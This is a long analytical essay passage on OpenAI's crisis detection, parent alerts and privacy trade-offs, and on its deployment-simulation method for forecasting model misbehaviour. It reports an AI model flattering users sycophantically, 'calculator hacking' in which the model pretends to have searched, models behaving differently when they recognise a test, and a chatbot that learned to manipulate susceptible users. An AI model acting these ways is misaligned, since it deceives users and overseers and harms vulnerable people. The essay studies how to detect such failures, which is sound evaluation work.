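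Human review is a good way to remove false alarms, but it takes a lot of people. If each of the 21,985 flags in the earlier example took ten minutes to read, a company would need about 92 reviewers working 40-hour weeks. With 800 million users instead of 10 million, it would need about 7,300. The strict setting would cut that to roughly 2,800, but reviewers would never see the conversations of half the people at risk.

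OpenAI's actual team seems to be far smaller. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, an investigation from late 2026, describes a tiny group that has to search millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. One former reader, Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI's April account stresses its reviewers' training and the limits on their access to private data, but neither helps much if a reviewer opens the conversation a week late.

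More reviewers wouldn't solve everything, because someone still has to decide what to do about a flagged conversation. OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT before the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Employees urged the company's leaders to warn the police, but the leaders decided against it, Christian writes in *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter's Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*, citing The Wall Street Journal.

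With hindsight the decision looks terrible. To judge whether it was unreasonable at the time, we would need to know how many similar conversations OpenAI had seen from people who never hurt anyone. If there were thousands, reporting them all would have sent the police to many innocent people. But the employees had read this conversation and thought it stood out, and human review is meant to provide that kind of judgment. In its April post, OpenAI says its criteria for going to the police are flexible because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date.

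### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links their account to their teenager's can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify the parent if its system and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. The notice contains only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe. When ChatGPT for Teens launched in August 2026, OpenAI added notices about eating disorders.

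In tests that the Youth AI Safety Institute published that October, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Fowler's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (2026), the institute's own account of the work, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old who had hurt herself before and talked about it for 15 minutes. In a 30-minute conversation on a different account, the tester wrote that they needed a plan to end their life. Some conversations lasted an hour.

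Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports a test in which 450 prompts led to two alerts. Many prompts belonged to the same conversation, and a parent needs only one message about each conversation, so the result doesn't mean OpenAI missed 448 alerts. The number of accounts is a better guide. If a new account had a 20% chance of triggering an alert, there would be only about a 7% chance of seeing none on 12 accounts, so the true alert rate for similar conversations on similar accounts was probably quite low.

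According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI objected that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute received alerts only on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations, and suspects instead that the system relies more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

The published results fit both explanations, because the new accounts had little history and were recently linked. The institute could distinguish between the two by linking some new accounts, using them only for homework for a week, and then having one severe conversation on each. OpenAI would be right if the alerts arrived, but if they didn't, the delay in linking couldn't be the reason.

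A mother who sets up the alerts tonight because something her son said frightened her may have no protection for several hours, and she probably needs it most on the first night. If the institute is right, she may have none for weeks. OpenAI could at least show parents a message that the link isn't active yet.

The alerts also can't reach parents who haven't linked an account. If a teenager registers as an adult, OpenAI's age prediction has to move them to the teen version, which can take up to two weeks. OpenAI says it gives these teenagers some extra protection in the meantime. The institute's adult-registered test accounts never switched during many days of testing, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI says it deliberately requires several signals instead of accepting a stated age.

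OpenAI planned to let adults choose a trusted contact it could notify when the user might need support. It first raised the idea in August 2025, and in April 2026 it said the feature was coming soon. Asking for consent in advance avoids much of the problem with false alarms, since the user has already accepted that OpenAI might sometimes notify the contact unnecessarily. But people who hide their distress from everyone may be the least likely to name a contact.

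### The privacy objection

Scanning more conversations, or acting on more flags, would expose more private conversations to strangers. In the earlier example, human reviewers would read the chats of 9,985 people a week who were never at risk. Some of them will have written about an affair, an abortion or a crime committed against them. Notifying a parent can also harm a teenager if the parent is causing the teenager's distress.

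Users have reason to doubt that access granted for safety would be used only for safety. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these chats contain sensitive personal information. Hundreds of contractors reportedly do this work. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Europe's highest court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data must tell users about it.

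The most practical version of the objection is that people will stop confiding in ChatGPT if they expect it to tell someone. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old policy analyst, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, parents or best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She might not have told ChatGPT either if she had expected it to alert someone.

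Such an effect could cancel out the gain from a better detector. Suppose that wider scanning raises recall from 80% to 90%, but one in ten of the 15,000 people at risk stops mentioning it. The detector then finds 90% of 13,500 people, or 12,150, which is only 150 more than before. The 1,500 who stop mentioning it also get no supportive reply. If one in five stopped, the detector would find fewer people than before.

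The first reply to the objection is that software already reads every message, because ChatGPT couldn't answer otherwise. A second program that checks for danger adds little intrusion as long as its result only changes ChatGPT's response or brings up a hotline number. OpenAI's March study also shows that a company can run classifiers on millions of conversations without a person reading them. Rottenberg's case supports the reply as well as the objection, because she died and the one party that knew about her suicidal thoughts had no way of telling anyone.

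The objection applies strongly to giving more people access to chats, but only weakly to automatic detection that stays inside the conversation. Under a reasonable policy, OpenAI would scan chats widely, respond within the chat by default, and reserve human review for the highest scores or for repeated flags like Raine's. It would contact outside parties only if the user had consented in advance or the danger was very serious and immediate. OpenAI's stated rules are fairly close to this, so the main question is whether its system follows them. OpenAI could also reassure users by banning the use of safety reviews for training or marketing, and by publishing how many chats its staff open.

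### Who can check

A California law will soon make some data on crisis referrals public. Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025 and in effect since January 1, 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. As signed, the law requires each report to give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols, without personal information about users.

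The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. ChatGPT plausibly qualifies, given how many people have become attached to it, though OpenAI could argue that it is a general-purpose tool.

A count of referrals is a poor measure of safety. In the worked example, a company that sent one referral for every flag would report 21,985, and the state couldn't tell that 9,985 were unnecessary or that 3,000 people who needed a referral hadn't received one. A chatbot that gave everyone a hotline number would report the highest total. OpenAI's defence of its teen version has the same weakness. The company told Fried that its larger-scale data showed more hotline resources appearing for users under 18. That increase could mean better detection, more teenagers in distress or more false alarms.

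The law requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. If the state interpreted that requirement to include publishing precision and recall, the reports would be far more useful.

OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors might allow a closer look at flagged conversations. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work as embedded assessors, each within an agreed scope. Assessors could examine flagged conversations only if they and OpenAI included them in that scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce would be the obvious choice for this work, since it has already studied how chatbots treat simulated users in crisis. It would need access to real flags, including those reviewers dismissed, and to a sample of conversations the detector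 did not flag.

Several states had subpoenaed OpenAI by June 2026 in an investigation into the safety of ChatGPT's users, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). States can use subpoenas to demand records that a voluntary agreement leaves out, such as how long flagged chats waited for a reviewer, although investigators may keep what they find confidential for years.

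## Forecasting harmful behaviour from real conversations

Reviewing flagged chats can help only after a model is released. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in the April 2025 update partly because none measured it, but users noticed it within hours just by chatting. In 2026, OpenAI published two methods that use ordinary conversations to look for faults its tests miss. In one, AI models search past chats for signs that ChatGPT upset someone. In the other, OpenAI replays past chats with an unreleased model to predict how often it will misbehave.

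Such methods could help a lot in mental health. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tests of chatbots for mental health support rely mainly on small sets of simulated prompts, and that nobody knows how closely these resemble what real users write.

### Searching for conversations that went badly

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches past chats. Reasoning models, which OpenAI calls AI judges, review conversations from users who let the company use their data. Without needing a list of expected faults, the judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain it. They quote their evidence and group similar cases.

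In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete data but didn't make clear whether it should delete single cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows and didn't suggest a backup. The code was a fair reading of the request, so the reply might have passed if tested on its own. The fault became obvious only when the user ran the macro and complained that all their data was gone.

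In another case, ChatGPT gave someone increasingly aggressive advice on how to make a girl they liked cry. The judge flagged the conversation because the user was growing anxious, although the Model Spec rule that ChatGPT broke is meant to protect the girl.

Sheahan reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec. Reviewing these conversations is a useful start, but most breaches could still be in the others. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and 10% of those contain a breach, compared with 5% of the other 9,000. Judges who reviewed only the 1,000 and made no mistakes would find 100 conversations with breaches and miss 450.

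The search is especially poorly suited to finding sycophancy, because flattery usually improves people's mood. The café owner who hears that resigning on Monday is brave will probably leave the conversation happy, as will many people in a manic episode. The judges might notice a delusion that ends in panic, but only after the harm has happened.

OpenAI doesn't use the user's mood as a training target, which is sensible because rewarding a model for keeping people cheerful would teach it much the same thing as rewarding it for thumbs-up ratings.

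The judges seem able to recognize differences between models. Using only the text of conversations, they found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements and handled breaches of OpenAI's content rules better. These findings match what users and OpenAI had said about GPT-5.

Newer judges were also more accurate on a test set labelled by human experts, with GPT-5 doing better than o3 and o3 better than o1. Sheahan concluded that o1, then about a year old, had not been capable enough for this kind of audit. Bad behaviour was more common in the test set than it is in live traffic, so the judges' precision will be lower in live use.

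### How deployment simulation works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the replay method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who both worked on the paper, had also worked on the 2024 experiment in which a chatbot learned to manipulate the 2% of simulated users who were susceptible to it.

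The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't yet tracking.
4. OpenAI adds any important new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions for its graders, which are AI models that label each reply. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
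5. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user has spent six messages discussing a café with GPT-5.2 and then asks whether to resign. OpenAI would delete GPT-5.2's answer and have GPT-5.4 write a new one. The grader would label only the new answer, using the earlier messages as context.

A developer who samples everyday conversations doesn't have to imagine every situation in which a model might fail. Having graders count the actual failures also makes the forecast testable. If OpenAI predicts five failures per 100,000 replies and the graders find 50, the company can't easily blame unusually difficult prompts.

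OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 categories of misbehaviour, including lying about tools, making up facts and producing hateful content. OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and left out Temporary Chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Conversations that users held in Temporary Chat because the topic was too private would therefore be missing from the sample.

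The model is also less likely to notice this kind of test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether various conversations were tests, it classified 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, such as exam questions and coding tasks, the figure was at least 98.9%. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would look safer in conventional tests than it is. Test recognition probably mattered little in April 2025, since HH flattered testers as well as users.

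### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. Half of the forecasts were further off than that, some by much more.

OpenAI's least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

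In the best-known result, Williams and colleagues compared how well deployment simulation and OpenAI's usual tests predict whether a fault will become more or less common with the new model. The usual tests use difficult prompts from past conversations that had led to bad replies. Simulation was right 92% of the time, and the usual tests were right 54% of the time.

Those percentages come from only 13 of 27 comparisons, the ones in which the measured rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The 27 comparisons cover three successive model upgrades for each of the nine categories that had results from both methods.

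| Comparisons | Correct direction: simulation | Correct direction: difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |
| The 13 with a change of at least 1.5 times | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| The same 13 without extremism | 9 of 10 (90%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

The difficult prompts gave the wrong answer on six of the 13, and three of those errors were on extremism. No model failed the extremism test, so the test predicted no change each time, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. This is a weakness, since a test that every model passes can't show which is worse. But fewer than five replies per 100,000 were extremist, and simulation's advantage is much smaller when extremism is excluded.

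Large changes matter most to a developer, so it is reasonable to look at them separately. But OpenAI can identify them only by measuring the new rates after the release, so it wouldn't know beforehand whether a particular forecast belonged to the group with 92% accuracy. Across all 20 categories, simulation correctly forecast 84% of the large changes.

None of the 13 comparisons involved emotional reliance, mental health or self-harm. Emotional reliance and mental health had no matching scores from difficult prompts, and the self-harm rate never changed by a factor of 1.5. The 92% figure therefore doesn't show how well the simulation predicts the kinds of failure most relevant to users in crisis. The summary at the top of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* says that the simulation "correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time", but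 omits the condition about large changes, which appears further down.

### The comparison with no forecast at all

A developer could also skip the simulation and assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues preregistered a prediction that their method would beat this assumption for GPT-5.4, but the statistical test did not support it (*p* = 0.66). Although simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, its average score was slightly worse.

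Simulation did better than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, so assuming no change was hard to beat. But that assumption could never warn of a release like HH, and a warning is the main reason to make a forecast. Simulation can be worth running even if it is less accurate on average, provided that OpenAI doesn't treat every small predicted change as real.

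The researchers also revised their forecasts on April 20, 2026, more than six weeks after OpenAI published GPT-5.4's system card. They hadn't yet looked at the real results, so they couldn't have fitted the forecasts to them, but the revised forecasts weren't strictly made before the release. They later corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures. Both corrections made their own method look worse, which counts in favour of their honesty, and the paper gives the results before and after the changes.

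### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay conversations it had already had with users. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rates in real use. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system. These differences could arise from the software that generates the replies, or from tools such as web search, whose results change over time.

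The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to continue two sets of conversations, one that users had started with GPT-5.2 and one that they had started with GPT-5.4. The comparison measured the error that comes from replaying conversations with the previous model. If the simulation had been perfect in every other way, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

This is fairly encouraging, because engineers can work on differences in software more easily than they can predict how people will use a new model. By July 2026, the median error from the simulation itself was a factor of 1.2, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). That figure comes from replaying an old model on its own conversations, so it doesn't include any change in what users do.

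OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000 replies, and the sample would have a 37% chance of containing none. If ChatGPT wrote a billion replies a week, the same fault would occur about 5,000 times a week.

The audit for unknown faults works only when they are more common. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would find any new fault with at least 10 examples in about 700,000 conversations. A fault would have to occur at least once in about 35,000 replies for them to be confident of getting 10 examples. They found no new faults in the real GPT-5.4 conversations.

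How reassuring this is depends on whether the audit detects everything that occurs 10 times. The evidence that it does is one fairly common fault, calculator hacking, which the audit would have found before GPT-5.1's release if OpenAI had been using it. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit to its alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), noting that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

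### Emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm

Three of the 20 categories cover the harms in the lawsuits and in OpenAI's October 2025 estimates. A reply fails on emotional reliance if it encourages harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation between the user and ChatGPT. It fails on mental health if it mirrors, reinforces or escalates delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and on self-harm if it gives unsafe help with self-harm or suicide. The table shows failures per 100,000 replies.

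| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 times too low |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 times too low |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 times too high |

These figures count bad replies, not users in distress, so 32.1 per 100,000 is only coincidentally close to the 0.03% of messages with signs of emotional attachment in the October 2025 estimates.

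The emotional reliance forecast was far off. In all three categories, OpenAI would have forecast more accurately by assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2.

Williams and colleagues score direction by simulating both the old and new models and comparing the two simulated rates, so that any error common to both simulations cancels out. For emotional reliance, the forecast of 10.6 is below the old model's measured rate of 12.6, while the true rate rose to 32.1, but this doesn't show that the simulation got the direction wrong, because the measured rate isn't used in that comparison.

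Williams and colleagues correctly count the self-harm forecast of 5.5 as a prediction that failures would fall, because GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 6.2. Comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's measured rate of 5.1 would wrongly make it a prediction that they would rise. Their table of results on direction leaves out emotional reliance and mental health, because neither has scores from difficult prompts. The 10.6 therefore shows that OpenAI badly underestimated the rate, but not that the simulation got the direction wrong.

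OpenAI's public statements before the release were more clearly reassuring. The figures in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) imply a drop in failures per 100,000 replies from 16.2 to 9.6 for emotional reliance, from 5.4 to 2.7 for mental health, and from 3.6 to 2.7 for self-harm. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.4 was unlikely to cause very significant increases in disallowed behaviour. It expected the real rates to be lower than the forecasts because ChatGPT has other safeguards besides the model's training.

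A quite different test in the same document also gave a reassuring result on emotional reliance. In long conversations with simulated users, the share of acceptable replies rose from 95.3% for GPT-5.2 to 98.5% for GPT-5.4. Despite both results, the measured failure rate in real use then rose about 2.5 times.

That rise is too large to be due to chance. In a sample of 700,000 replies, about 225 would fail at a rate of 32.1 per 100,000, compared with about 88 at GPT-5.2's rate. The increase in mental health failures is much less certain. Even if both rates came from samples of that size, they would amount to only about 25 and 36 replies, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11.

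The model's users may have changed, which could explain the emotional reliance result. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on January 31, 2026, and the GPT-5.4 sample began on March 12. Between those dates, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some people attached to GPT-4o may have moved to GPT-5.4 and had more emotional conversations with it. Replaying older GPT-5.2 conversations could not have captured these.

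Nobody seems to have tested this idea, and it can't be the whole explanation. Differences between the two sets of conversations threw forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category, but the emotional reliance forecast was off by a factor of three, so the simulation itself must have contributed to the error.

GPT-5.4 may also have encouraged reliance more than GPT-5.2 did. OpenAI could test this by replaying the same recent conversations with both models. If GPT-5.4 failed far more often on identical conversations, a change in users couldn't be the reason.

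Week-to-week changes in failure rates make all these comparisons harder. In a typical category, the rate varied more over the life of one model than between one model and the next, so a single before-and-after comparison can make an ordinary fluctuation look like the effect of a new model. Changes to the system prompt could explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues think that replaying only the most recent conversations might improve the forecasts.

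### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI kept using the method but was more cautious about it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the pipeline "still experimental" and warned that some estimates had significant biases. In July, the company began publishing comparisons between two simulations, which should give a better idea of the direction of any change.

The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was that disallowed mental health replies would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI considered the change statistically significant at the 10% level but did not correct for testing several categories. At that level, about one in ten categories with no real change would appear significant by chance. The improvement is plausible, but this result alone is weak evidence for it.

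A rate of 0.03% is 30 per 100,000, about six times the 5.2 per 100,000 that OpenAI had measured for GPT-5.4 in March, but GPT-5.5 probably wasn't six times as bad. OpenAI says it couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecast against the model's real rates because it had changed its simulation pipeline too much since making the forecast. It promised to prioritise such checks in future.

Deployment simulation is more than another internal test because it is checked after release. The changes may well have been improvements, but without an overlap between the old and new pipelines, readers can't tell from the published rates whether ChatGPT's replies on mental health got better or worse over the year.

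OpenAI has also extended the method to coding agents, whose actions depend on files and tools that another AI model has to simulate. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI evidently still finds simulation useful, but these results don't measure how Astra treats distressed users.

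### Would it have caught the April update?

OpenAI could have tested the April update to GPT-4o by taking conversations with the previous version and having the updated model write the next replies. The updated model's flattery appeared in single replies to ordinary messages, which are common in a random sample. If the previous version flattered people excessively in 3% of its replies and the updated model did so in 9%, a sample of 1,000 replies from each would contain about 30 and 90 examples, respectively. OpenAI needed hundreds of thousands of conversations to study rare failures, but a much smaller test could have revealed the problem with the update.

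A replay also avoids the main weakness of the A/B test, because the grader isn't the person being flattered. A grader applying the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy could have failed the replies that users preferred.

But OpenAI would have had to make the grader check for sycophancy, which still wasn't one of the 20 categories in 2026. The mental health grader might have caught HH telling a user who had stopped their medication that it was proud of them. None of the 20 categories obviously covers telling a user who writes in misspelled English that their IQ is at least 130.

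The audit for unknown faults is meant to fill such gaps, and it might have caught the sycophancy, which was common and broke a written rule. But the audit would have been harder in April 2025 than in 2026, because GPT-5 didn't exist yet and Sheahan considered o1 too weak for this kind of work. An AI auditor trained on users' ratings might also have failed to flag a little extra praise.

OpenAI could, however, have counted flattery without a sophisticated auditor by running the classifiers from its March 2025 study on replies from HH and GG. This would have been a crude version of the 2026 method.

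The replay would also have needed HH's real system prompt and the users' stored memories, since both may have made the model's behaviour worse. Without them, OpenAI might have underestimated how badly the released model behaved.

A more basic limitation is that OpenAI simulates only one reply, so each replayed conversation tests the new model in a situation that the old model helped to create. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 conversations with the old model reach a point where the user is becoming delusional, but that 50 in every 100,000 would with the new model. If both models answer badly half the time at that point, replaying the old conversations would predict 5 bad replies per 100,000 conversations, when the true number would be 25.

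In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. That makes sense for most categories, because a user who asks for something illegal usually does so whichever model they use. But dependence can develop over weeks and across many chats. The follow-up measurements for GPT-5.4 covered only days 7 to 21 after its release, so they too would have missed much of any harm that took months to appear.

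Deployment simulation could also miss a slow decline if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before. A replay could have shown that HH was worse than GG and still made GG look acceptable, though Altman also seems to have found GG too sycophantic. If five updates in a row each made flattery 1.3 times as common, none would reach the 1.5 threshold, but flattery would end up 3.7 times as common as at the start. OpenAI could prevent this by also setting a fixed limit on the rate.

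Another reason for caution is that Williams and colleagues tested their forecasts only on GPT-5's Thinking models, which reason before they answer. HH didn't reason first, and neither do the Instant models that many people use by default. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) includes difficult prompts and simulated conversations about mental health, but no section on deployment simulation. OpenAI has no obvious technical reason to leave Instant models out, since the model only has to reply to an existing conversation.

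If OpenAI had included a sycophancy grader, deployment simulation would very probably have detected HH's sycophancy before its release. It would have predicted much less accurately how many people would become dependent on the model or lose touch with reality while using it.

### Testing with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish their conversations without their names.

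To test whether WildChat could replace its private data, OpenAI had newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

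*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. This is better than one might expect from conversations that were two or three years old, but still too imprecise for many purposes. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, for example, the forecast could be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000, and one forecast in 20 would be even further off.

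Being unable to see a model's private reasoning should matter less for mental health than for deception. OpenAI's graders read that reasoning to judge whether a model knowingly made something up, but they judge disallowed content, including emotional reliance and delusions, without it. In these categories, an outsider who sees only the reply has the same evidence as OpenAI's graders.

The bigger problem is that bad replies are rare and WildChat's conversations are short. At GPT-5.4's measured rates, 100,000 replies would include about four self-harm failures and five mental health failures, too few for an outsider to tell whether the next model was somewhat better or worse. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, which is too short for someone to become dependent on a chatbot, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

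WildChat would be much better for detecting common faults such as flattery. Sheahan and Carroll used only 10,000 of its prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. The 11 models that also appeared in a separate ranking, based on Anthropic's Petri tool, were in nearly the same order there. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, and that both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults rather than dangerous ones.

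A tester looking for excessive flattery needs to find an ordinary fault. On the day of HH's release, an outside group with a sycophancy grader and access to the model could have used WildChat to compare it with older ones. To study dependence, researchers would need a newer collection that includes long, emotional conversations, which people are probably least willing to donate.
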